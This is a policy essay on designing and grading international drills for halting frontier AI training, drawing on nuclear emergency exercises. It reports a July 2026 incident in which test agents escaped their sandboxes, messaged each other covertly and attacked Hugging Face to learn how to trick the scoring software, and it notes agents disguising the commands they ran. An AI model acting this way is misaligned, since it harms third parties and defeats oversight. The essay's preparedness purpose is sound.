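Some prominent researchers don't believe that AI could escape human control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system able to rule people could suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential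 catastrophe.

Others think the risk is far too high to accept. Lee (2026) reports in *Secure What Is Already Here* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent a "not unreasonable" estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 per cent over the same period.

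There is also no agreement on what a disaster would look like. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), many researchers worry less about AI agents turning on humanity than about people using AI against their enemies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi". An exercise needs specific scenarios, but Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, admitted that these are "very difficult to convey". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a middle position, seeing little evidence that agents act of their own volition but pointing out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

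Experts also disagree on what evidence would be enough. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response, a gap that also held up players in earlier games. Gruetzemacher counts an event as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and notes that other frameworks use broader definitions. The July break-in at Hugging Face might qualify under a broader definition, but it probably doesn't under his, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it noticed them.

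### Start after the decision

A script can open by stating that two governments agreed an hour ago to stop all training runs above 10^25 FLOP for 30 days. The script gives no reason for the halt, so LeCun and Hinton, who disagree about the danger, could both take part without conceding anything. The organisers can then measure how long each step takes without first settling the dispute.

Leaving the reason for the halt out of the scenario causes practical problems. Lawyers can't draft the finding of danger that the Frontier Act would require without the facts. Engineers can't tell whether safety tests on an unfinished model may continue, because that depends on what people fear about it. Staff also need to know whether rogue agents might be inside government networks, because if so, they shouldn't trust the main message channel.

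Exercise control can fill these gaps with a one-page certificate stating that the legal conditions are met, that safety tests may continue and that the networks are sound. The exercise then doesn't test any of these points, so the organisers should publish the certificate with the results. The design also doesn't test how willingly people would carry out an order they considered foolish.

### Let each state choose its own trigger

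In another design, each government privately writes down an event that would make it consider a halt. One might choose an attack on its banks by AI agents, and another might choose the theft of a powerful model by terrorists. Exercise control then tells each government that its own event has happened. No government has to accept a rival's view of the danger, and the organisers learn what would lead each one to consider a halt. If a government says that no event would, that is also useful to know before anyone drafts a treaty.

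Those two examples also show how the design can fail. Both involve models that already exist, so a halt on training would do little about either. The bank attack would call for action within the hour and the theft might call for a manhunt, so the governments could end up with two incompatible orders, or with none. Exercise control should therefore ask each government to explain how stopping training would help with its chosen event, and to pick another event if it can't.

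Some governments may refuse to write down what evidence would lead them to halt. A rival that learned this threshold would know how far it could go, and opponents at home could treat it as a promise to halt. For this reason, only the government's own nationals on the exercise control team should read its answer. This design can't test whether one government can persuade another, because each receives evidence it has already said it would accept. In a real crisis, the evidence would probably come from one country, and the other would have to decide whether to believe it.

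### Borrow a real event: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models worked as agents on isolated computers, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact found a way to leave each other messages, and some reached the internet. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

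The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was the source when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

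OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen.

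The first explanation was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) described the attack in its 21 July statement as a search for the answers to the test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, its version of that software didn't make the check that the agents were trying to evade.

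In this incident, the victim noticed before the developer did, an early warning reached the wrong people, and the first official account needed correcting. That sequence is more useful to a scenario writer than most invented scenarios. The writer can reuse all of it without describing how the agents broke in, and participants with opposite views of AI can accept that these things happened.

They will still disagree about what the events mean. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, the isolated computers that were supposed to contain the agents. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that agents don't go rogue. He says software pursues its objective by every available route unless people set limits, and that talk of rogue agents lets the companies off too lightly.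 OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view, that compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

The incident is also an awkward trigger for a training halt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which is inference, so a halt that allowed inference to continue would not have stopped them. However, OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised messaging became more common as a training run progressed. A scenario could add an invented report that other developers' training methods produce the same behaviour, but the script should label it as invented.

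A drill based on July also can't test how officials would respond to a danger unlike anything they have seen. Participants know the real incident ended without a catastrophe, so they may wait for the drill to end the same way.

### Give ambiguous evidence

The most demanding design tests the decision itself. Players receive evidence that could indicate a serious danger or an ordinary fault, without being told which.

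A small calculation shows why reasonable people may disagree even when they read the same file. Suppose one minister starts with a 10 per cent belief that a training run has produced a model capable of escaping control, and another starts at 0.1 per cent. They then receive a report that is 20 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. The rule for updating is

odds after = odds before × 20

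The first minister's estimate of the probability that the danger is real rises to 69 per cent and the second's to about 2 per cent, and both have reasoned correctly. To bring the second minister to even odds, the report would have to be about 1,000 times more likely if the danger were real than if it were not. The scenario writer partly decides who wins the argument by choosing how strong the evidence is.

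The two ministers might still agree on what to do. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reported that Dario Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars", while Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched". If the loss would be $500 billion and a halt would cost $5 billion, a halt that is certain to prevent the loss is worth ordering whenever the probability of the loss is above 1 per cent, so both ministers should favour it. If the halt has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the threshold rises to 10 per cent and they disagree.

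After each inject, players should therefore write down, as percentages, how likely they think the danger is and how likely a halt is to prevent it. The organisers could then tell whether a deadlock came from the evidence, from players' prior beliefs or from doubts that a halt would work.

This design leaves execution untested if the players decide against a halt. It is also hard to mark because the organisers disagree about the right answer. Ministers may also decide more boldly in an exercise than they would if a real industry were at risk.

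### Should the decision and the execution be separate exercises?

The main argument for testing the decision to halt separately from the halt itself is that a dispute over the trigger could otherwise take up the whole exercise. If ministers spend 30 hours debating whether a model is dangerous, the engineers never receive an order and the organisers learn nothing about the engineers' work. Separation makes it easier for sceptical governments to send technical staff, because nobody has to endorse the scenario. It also makes faults easier to trace, because a late decision can't be the reason for a late stop.

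The argument against separating the decision from its execution is that the decision may take most of the time. More than seven weeks passed between late May, when OpenAI's internal team saw the first messages, and the alert of 19 July. An execution drill timed from the order to halt would have missed all of that, and perhaps much of the delay in OpenAI's September failure, which involved confusion over whether to stop the run at all.

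Separation also makes the order unrealistically clear. Leaders who disagree tend to compromise, perhaps by exempting defence work or halving the length of the halt, and the resulting order may be hard for an engineer to follow. Officials who regularly practise with unexplained orders might also lose the habit of asking for reasons, which they would need if a future leader misused the power.

On balance, the first exercises should test decision and execution separately, so that ordinary faults can be found with little effort. Later exercises should join the two but keep a separate clock for each. The engineers would receive the leaders' agreed text as written, however clumsy. If the leaders hadn't agreed by a set hour, exercise control would record the deadlock and issue a prepared order so that everyone else could continue. This arrangement is based on the arguments above, and no one is known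 to have tried it for a halt.

### When the scenario becomes the evidence

*The Day After 2* (Lawson, October 2026) argues that AI companies' disaster planning repeats a script from thirty years of American debate about cybersecurity. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable and the public will panic. News media then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, reasoning that such serious people would not worry without cause.

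One of his examples is a 1996 RAND study that imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. He writes that in the current war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. RAND made "the day after" an official planning method in the early 1990s, and its recent AGI games still use the phrase.

Lawson's earlier paper, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, suggested that frightening scenarios had helped lead the United States to appoint a White House cybersecurity chief and create a military Cyber Command. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, made a related complaint about policymakers who use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* explains that such stories mislead because the writer picks an apocalyptic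 ending and works backwards, including only the steps that lead there. Writers of a halt exercise face the same temptation, because the organisers need a halt by a certain hour.

Using a real event doesn't fully answer the criticism. A Lawfare article applied the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to the Hugging Face breach, meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so serves as advertising for it. The article argued that OpenAI had turned a crisis to its advantage, though it did not accuse the company of staging the breach. Lawson criticises companies trying to influence Congress, but the criticism applies equally to people who want a halt, since they would gain if the press reported that ministers had "faced an AI takeover" and decided to stop training.

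Lawson accepts that planning for an uncertain future is worthwhile, which leaves the problem of others misusing a scenario. Three precautions would help prevent this.

- Sceptics should join the writing team with the power to strike out an inject or attach a written objection. A single sceptic among ten believers would be decoration, so a third of the team would be a reasonable minimum. Some will refuse, because their names would make the scenario look more credible.
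- Some scenarios should be false alarms in which the right answer is not to halt. The facts that settle the matter have to be available before the decision, or else players who order a brief halt as a precaution have done nothing wrong.
- The organisers should publish their assumptions and mark each one as documented, shown only in a laboratory or invented. Few reporters will read the whole list, so the invented parts belong in the first paragraph of any press release.

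A dull title would help too. "Exercise 4" is less likely to reach a headline than "Robot Insurgency".

### A scenario for 36 hours

The scenario below covers both the decision to halt training and the execution of the halt. It is a functional exercise with two invented companies, Alder in the United States and Birch in China. Operators work from simulated job lists. The exercise begins at 8 p.m. on a Sunday in Washington, which is Monday morning in Beijing. Every message carries the exercise markings described earlier.

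| Hour | Inject | Function tested | Response expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A data-storage company tells Washington that AI agents from Alder's data centre have entered its systems | Handling an outside report | The duty officer logs it, calls Alder on a known number and wakes the responsible official |
| 2 | Alder finds nothing wrong, but an hour of its monitoring records is missing | Judging incomplete evidence | Officials ask Alder to preserve its records, call the storage company back and send in outside evaluators |
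| 4 | Alder confirms that the agents were its own and stops them. One evaluator blames a leaky sandbox, another the way Alder trains its models | Weighing rival explanations | Officials write down what would settle the question and alert Beijing, without yet proposing a halt |
| 7 | Birch, which uses similar training methods, tells Beijing that it has seen the same behaviour | Sharing bad news with a rival | Beijing passes on the finding but keeps Birch's technical secrets |
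| 10 | Time for a decision runs out | Turning a decision into an order | Leaders jointly halt runs above 10^25 FLOP from hour 16 to hour 34, or record why they won't. Exercise control then issues a prepared order |
| 12 | The Chinese translation of the order covers only new runs | Reading back the order | The sender notices the difference and issues a corrected order with a new number |
| 14 | Alder's lawyers object that nobody has shown its current run to be dangerous | Giving the order legal force | The official signs a mock order or records which power is missing |
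| 16 | A job that Birch's operator has just stopped restarts by itself | Stopping the runs | Night staff notice, stop it by hand and report the true time |
| 21 | Power readings suggest training at a Birch site. The real cause is a cooling pump | Confirming the halt | American officials ask for records and a visit before accusing anyone |
| 28 | The evaluators need weeks to find the cause. Alder offers a repair that has worked in one small test | Deciding whether to resume | Leaders set conditions for resuming or vote to extend, with written reasons |
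| 34 | The halt ends. One checkpoint doesn't match its recorded hash | Resuming | Staff restart from a verified copy, and by hour 36 both governments have confirmed the end of the halt |

The hour-28 inject reflects METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Leaders in a real halt would probably also have to decide whether to resume training without knowing the cause. If participants in the exercise vote to extend the halt, exercise control records the vote but still ends the halt on time.

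In the script, as in July, an outside company raises the alarm, the developer is slow to recognise its own agents, and experts disagree about the cause. The script's missing records have less direct support. Cotra reports that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts her team examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another, but the team saw no agent succeed in altering its records afterwards.

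The scenario invents Birch's finding, Birch's willingness to report it and Beijing's willingness to pass it on. The plot depends on all three, because without them China would have little reason to stop anything. The timing is also optimistic, since Alder identifies its agents within four hours, whereas OpenAI took about a week after the attack's peak. A fast result in this drill would therefore not show how quickly anyone would detect a real incident.

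A false-alarm version can use the same first three injects. In that version, the storage company had hired Alder to test its defences but forgotten to tell its night staff, and the gap in the records came from planned maintenance. Anyone who called the company's head of security at hour 2 would learn about the contract. At hour 7, Birch reports that it has looked for similar behaviour and found none. Exercise control should choose the version by lot just before the start and keep the result from the players. If the leaders still order a halt at hour 10, observers should find out whether anyone called the head of security and, if so, why the answer never reached the leaders.

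## How often should each part be exercised, and how should results be judged?

Message tests should happen every month because contact lists go out of date that fast. Exercising the whole mechanism every three years is probably enough, provided that organisers run partial exercises in between and repeat a test whenever somebody fails it or the thing it covers changes. The IAEA's nuclear exercises are the best model for this schedule but a weaker one for judging results, since participants in the 2005 exercise largely graded themselves.

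### The nuclear ladder

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them. The IAEA tests both with Convention Exercises (ConvEx), which have three levels, according to its *EPR exercises and training*.

ConvEx-1 checks whether each country's contact point answers an alert at any hour, and how quickly. According to the IAEA's *EPR Insights* (2020), contact has to happen within a set time, and staff confirm the registered details during the same test. Each ConvEx-2 exercise tests one part of the system, identified by a letter. In ConvEx-2b, some countries ask for help and others offer it. ConvEx-2c simulates an emergency that crosses borders, and ConvEx-2f practises coordinating public statements. ConvEx-3 tests the whole system over several days.

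Small exercises are far more common than large ones. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a chapter of its 2018 annual report, reports 14 ConvEx exercises that year and 35 national exercises in which the agency took part. Attendance can still be poor. Only six of the 18 eligible international organisations joined the first ConvEx-2f. The agency was also still urging some member states to name a contact point.

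Exercises held on a fixed schedule sometimes test things nobody planned to test. A ConvEx-2b exercise fell in the last week of March 2020, when many of the staff had just started working from home because of the coronavirus. The IAEA went ahead with 35 countries and found out whether they could arrange emergency assistance remotely.

The latest ConvEx-3 simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant. It ran for 36 hours on 24 and 25 June 2025, with more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). Romania had already practised on a smaller scale in October 2023, when it hosted a ConvEx-2c with 62 countries and organisations, as the IAEA's *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness* reported.

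The official interval for a ConvEx-3 is three to five years. The exercises since 2005 took place in 2005, 2008, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, an average gap of four years.

Attendance figures for these exercises can overstate participation. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2005) Exercise Report* (2005) lists 62 participating countries, but a country could choose "minimal participation", which meant receiving messages and confirming the important ones. The report gives grades for only eight of the 62. A halt programme should count the states that answered a message separately from those that practised stopping anything.

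### What should set the interval?

Staff turnover, cost and the pace of change all matter, and they affect each step of a halt differently.

If 3 per cent of the people in an exercise leave their posts each month, the average official stays for about 33 months. At that rate, 69 per cent of them are still in place after one year and 23 per cent after four years, the usual gap between ConvEx-3 exercises.

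The IAEA can tolerate that gap partly because its staff get other practice. In 2018 it held 74 classes for 206 staff who respond to emergencies. It also learned of 313 real or suspected radiation events that year and took action in 60 of them. A desk set up to receive halt orders would get almost no real messages, so its staff would have to gain nearly all their experience from drills.

Cost and preparation time both favour longer gaps between the big exercises, and organisers tend to underestimate the preparation time. The IAEA asked for a host for its 2005 exercise in November 2002 and received no offer for 11 months. It accepted Romania's proposal in December 2003, and the exercise took place 17 months later. If an AI exercise took that long to prepare, its technical details would be out of date before the exercise took place. The scenario's writers could settle the procedures early and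 fill in the computing limit, chip types and training methods in the last month.

### How quickly a contact list goes stale

Now suppose that 3 per cent of contact details become wrong each month, because somebody changes jobs or an office gets a new number. The chance that one contact is still right after *m* months is 0.97^m. With one contact in each of 40 states, the chance that all 40 are right is

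(0.97^m)^40

After three months that is 2.6 per cent. On average, three or four states would have the wrong details, and nobody would know which ones.

With two contacts in each state, the sender loses touch with a state only when both are wrong. If they go wrong independently, the chance of reaching all 40 is

[1 − (1 − 0.97^m)^2]^40

which is about 74 per cent after three months.

| Months since the last check | One contact in each state | Two independent contacts in each state |
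|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 96% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 74% |
| 6 | Under 0.1% | 32% |
| 12 | Practically zero | 2% |

Adding a second contact therefore helps more than testing a single contact often, and a programme with 40 states needs both. If only the United States and China took part, one contact each would still give an 83 per cent chance after three months.

The 74 per cent figure holds only if a state's two contacts fail independently. Two officials in the same ministry may lose their numbers on the same day when the ministry moves or reorganises. If half of the monthly changes affected both contacts at once, the figure would fall to about 15 per cent. The contacts should therefore sit in different institutions with separate telephone systems, for example a foreign ministry and a military command centre.

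The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the first few tests would replace it with a measured rate. If only 1 per cent of details went stale each month, testing every three months might be enough.

### Is a gap of several years too long for AI?

Cernavodă hosted ConvEx-3 in both 2005 and 2025. A power reactor changes slowly, so much of what the staff learned in the first exercise probably still applied twenty years later.

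AI systems and the computers that train them change much faster. The IAEA held its 2021 exercise about a year before ChatGPT was released. If the computing power of newly sold chips continued to double every nine months, as in Epoch AI's data, it would grow about fortyfold in the four years between two full exercises. Even by the slowest estimate Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 80 in that time. An operator who had practised finding training runs above 10^25 FLOP might be looking for the wrong runs by the next exercise.

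A long gap between exercises is most dangerous for the steps that involve machines, which are stopping the training runs and confirming that others have stopped theirs, because the other parts of a halt change more slowly. Reaching a minister at night will probably be much the same in 2029 as in 2026, and laws can stay the same for years.

Nuclear regulators, too, supplement the four-year international exercise with more frequent ones. American nuclear plants must hold an evaluated emergency exercise every two years and vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle so that staff can't predict them.

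For AI, a calendar should set the longest permitted gap, and certain events should bring a test forward. The deadlines below are suggestions.

- A new law, or a court ruling on an old one, leads to a new legal drill in that country within 60 days.
- A new kind of data centre, chip or training method leads to a new job-sorting test before the first large run that uses it.
- A new duty office or telephone number leads to a message test the same day.
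- A failed test leads to another attempt within 90 days, after somebody has fixed the fault.
- A real incident leads to a review within a month and a test of whichever step went worst.

News of this kind comes almost weekly in AI, and staff who exercise constantly will stop taking the exercises seriously. Each event should therefore prompt a retest of only the step it affects, so a new chip would not require another mock hearing with a judge. Organisers can also combine several events in one test.

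### A proposed three-year calendar

The proposed calendar below assumes that the United States and China take part in everything and that 38 other states join only the message tests. The cost of the live pause is the earlier idle-chip estimate of under $500,000 plus staff time, and the cost of the full-scale exercise is that of the nuclear inspection exercise in Jordan, also given earlier. The other costs are rough guesses.

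| Exercise | How often | Times in three years | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message test to every contact | Monthly | 36 | $10,000 |
| Order with a fault, a forged signature or a dead main channel | Every three months | 12 | $50,000 |
| Legal drill in each country | Yearly | 6 | $200,000 |
| Job sorting and a stop on a test cluster in each country | Every six months | 12 | $150,000 |
| Tabletop exercise on whether to halt | Yearly | 3 | $300,000 |
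| One-hour pause of a real run in each country | Yearly from the second year | 4 | $1 million |
| Inspection drill at one declared site in each country | Yearly from the second year | 4 | $500,000 |
| 36-hour functional exercise | Once, in the second year | 1 | $3 million |
| Full-scale exercise with inspectors and several providers | Once, late in the third year | 1 | $20 million |

The total is about $34 million, roughly three-fifths of it for the last exercise. The total is less than a fifth of the value of the chip time that one large training run would lose in a 30-day halt.

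Judging by how long Romania's took, work on the full-scale exercise would have to start in the first year. If money or political patience ran short, organisers should shrink the full-scale exercise to one site in each country before cutting the monthly and half-yearly tests. The small tests reveal ordinary faults that somebody can fix in an afternoon. But some faults appear only when the steps run together, such as a night shift going home without passing on a corrected order. The European Commission's team noticed this danger in 2005 when it worked in nine-hour shifts, and recommended a longer overlap between them.

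### What counts as a pass

The working group for the 2005 nuclear exercise approved five objectives beforehand, which is good practice. But the objective on exchanging information was to test whether staff took the relevant actions in a "timely and appropriate" way, and reasonable people can disagree about what that means.

The simulated accident began at 3:00 a.m. UTC, and the plant stopped the first release of radioactive material at 4:00. Romania's first message reached the IAEA at 4:49, and the agency made it available to the other countries at 6:31, three and a half hours after the accident began. The IAEA still met its goal of activating its emergency centre within 120 minutes, and its evaluator rated every objective "satisfactory", although the first shift was slow to start, according to the report.

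The 120 minutes covered only the agency's part of the delay, but a country downwind would care about the total. In a halt exercise, the clock should therefore run from the leaders' decision to the last change in a model's weights, with each step timed separately.

A more exact method comes from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), the US government's standard guidance for designing and judging emergency exercises. Planners first choose objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. They then break each objective into critical tasks and list these in a guide for evaluators. Evaluators give one of four ratings: "performed without challenges", "performed with some challenges", "performed with major challenges" or "unable to be performed".

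For the read-back of a halt order, a measurable objective is that the duty desk checks both signatures, rings the sender on a number from its own list, and reads back the scope, start and end without an error, all within 60 minutes. Testing whether the desk handles the order properly would be a vague objective.

A desk that does all this in 40 minutes gets the top rating. One that takes 58 minutes because staff were unsure who should telephone is rated as having performed with some challenges. If the desk reads the order back correctly but this delays it for hours in passing the order on, that might count as a major challenge. A desk that takes 90 minutes or reads back the wrong end date has failed, even if its staff were calm and professional.

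Organisers shouldn't average the ratings into one score, because a programme with a good average could still have one step that nearly always fails. Even if each of the four steps of a halt worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work at once only 66 per cent of the time.

### From a failure to a repair

HSEEP also sets out what happens after the exercise. Participants meet immediately for a "hot wash", where they say what went well or badly before they forget it. The evaluators meet separately to compare notes and look for causes, then draft an after-action report. Senior officials from the organisations concerned meet to agree on corrections, and an improvement plan lists each correction with an owner and a deadline.

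Here is how part of such a plan might look after the 36-hour exercise with Alder and Birch, the two invented companies.

| Finding | Cause | Correction | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped job ran again for 50 minutes | Staff left automatic restart on | Add it to the stop procedure and block restarts centrally | Birch's head of cluster operations | 30 days | Night-time stop on a test cluster |
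| The translated order covered only new runs | The translator had no approved term for "continue training" | Agree on a bilingual list of terms | One named official in each foreign ministry | 45 days | Faulty order at the next quarterly drill |
| Nobody could sign after 10 p.m. | The deputy had no written authority | Issue a standing delegation | The ministry's chief lawyer | 60 days | Unannounced legal drill |

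The real plan should name people, because a department can't be held responsible for a missed deadline in the way that a person can. It should also name a successor for anyone about to leave.

An exercise achieves little if the faults it finds are not fixed. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in October 2016, in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise's report found that the country's plans and capacity would not cope with a severe pandemic and made 22 recommendations. According to evidence at the later Covid inquiry, officials had completed fewer than half of them when the coronavirus arrived. Completing them all might not have changed very much, because the exercise dealt with a different disease.

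A correction should count as finished only after a retest, because the person who made it and their manager will both believe that it worked. The retest should differ slightly from the original test, for example by using a different scheduler or shift. Otherwise, it may show only that staff remember the answer.

### Who should mark the work

In the 2005 nuclear exercise, the IAEA's Rafael Martincic was both lead controller and lead evaluator for the international part, so he judged an exercise he had helped to run. He was lead evaluator again for the 2013 exercise in Morocco and wrote the report on it. Fifteen countries and organisations named their own chief controllers and evaluators in 2005, and in 11 of them the same people did both jobs.

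The 60 grades in the report don't clearly show that participants marked themselves more generously when their chief evaluator was also their controller. These participants gave themselves "excellent" 42 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent where the jobs were separate. They also gave themselves "unsatisfactory" more often, mostly because the UN's humanitarian office failed itself on all four objectives it tested. Hungary, by contrast, gave itself five excellents. The numbers are small, and nearly every evaluator worked for the body under evaluation, so the comparison can't show how an outsider would have graded them.

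Across all participants, 54 of the 60 grades were "satisfactory" or "excellent". The response may have been good, or the markers may have been lenient. An independent evaluator at a sample of the sites would have helped to distinguish the two.

Each important desk in a halt exercise could have two evaluators, one from the host country and one from the other side, who keep separate logs and compare them only afterwards. Most emergency exercises lack this option, which exists here because the main participants distrust each other. Both governments would have reason to believe the logs where they agree, and any disagreement would itself be a finding. Some rooms would be too sensitive for a foreign evaluator, so a cleared evaluator from another agency of the host government would have to fill in. The exercise report should identify the results that only the host government's evaluators observed.

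### Publishing results without losing candour

People speak less freely when they expect their mistakes to be made public. Organisers have differed on how widely to share exercise results. The IAEA planned to post the results of its March 2020 exercise on a restricted website for member states to learn from, whereas NATO publicly released an *Evaluation & Impact Report* on a large emergency exercise held in Bulgaria in 2025.

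Another approach is to publish only what everybody accepts. *Exercise Report*, by Asensio Bermejo and colleagues, describes a recent NATO and European Union exercise that produced 44 takeaways. A joint evaluation team picked the 20 most important, and all the participants had to agree on the final text. Requiring agreement makes people more likely to act on the findings, but it also lets each participant soften criticism of itself. A halt programme that used this method should therefore let evaluators attach a dissent.

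Secrecy also has drawbacks. The British government did not officially publish its Cygnus report until October 2020, four years after the exercise and months after a newspaper had obtained a copy. For most of that time, people outside government could not ask why so many recommendations had not been completed.

The Bank of England publishes the weaknesses commonly found when hired hackers test banks' defences, but it does not name the banks. This is a useful compromise, but anonymity is harder in a halt exercise with only two main governments, because if one of two legal drills failed, outsiders would soon guess which. A public summary could instead give the date, the objectives, the number of tasks tried and failed at each step, and the number of corrections past their deadline. The governments would get the full report, and each company would get the details of its own sites.

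The number of overdue corrections is the most important figure to publish. It lets legislators and journalists see whether anyone is fixing the faults, and it reveals little that an attacker could use.

### Drills that everyone passes

Almost everyone involved in an exercise wants it to go well. Organisers need participants to come back, participants don't want to embarrass their ministers, and ministers want good news. The director of the IAEA's emergency centre said that the 2025 nuclear exercise had "demonstrated the strength of international cooperation" on the day it ended, before the agency had compiled the participants' feedback.

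Preparation can also unintentionally make a test easier. Before the 2005 exercise, Romania trained all its staff to activate the emergency system, and the organisers held a communications test a week beforehand. Romania then rated its activation "excellent". Training people is a good use of an exercise, but the result is weak evidence of how well the same staff would do on an ordinary night.

Sometimes people distort exercise results deliberately. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported on a mock attack at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Guards had seen computer simulations of the attack beforehand, which made their good results unreliable. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the plant's fences and reached the building that stores its enriched uranium. The events are too far apart to blame one on the other, but they show that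 a good score can be weak evidence of good security.

Unannounced and more realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and there is some evidence that they produce different results. Congress's auditors reported in 2000 that American airport screeners did significantly worse as tests came closer to what a real attacker might try. In 2015, according to ABC News, undercover teams got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. These results show that hard tests find weaknesses that easy ones miss, but not that they make people better at the job, which depends on what managers do with the results.

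People also need to be able to fail a drill without being punished. TIBER-EU, the European framework for testing banks with hired hackers, has no pass or fail mark, and only a small team inside the bank knows that the attack is a test. Besides shielding companies from penalties, a halt programme could promise staff that nobody will lose a job over an honest mistake in a drill. It should still penalise hiding a result, seeing the script in advance and leaving a known fault unrepaired.

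If nearly every participant passes, organisers should make the next exercise harder. A reasonable aim might be for participants to fail about one task in five, though that figure is a guess. Raising the difficulty makes improvement hard to measure, because the pass rate may stay flat while the staff get much better. School examiners deal with this by repeating a few old questions in each new paper. A halt programme could likewise repeat a few standard tasks, such as the 60-minute read-back, in each exercise and change everything else.

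The greatest danger of an easy drill is that a leader will trust the result. A president who has heard for three years that the halt procedure works may put off other precautions, believing that a halt is available. A briefing on the exercises should therefore begin with the step that failed most recently and the date of its last unannounced test.
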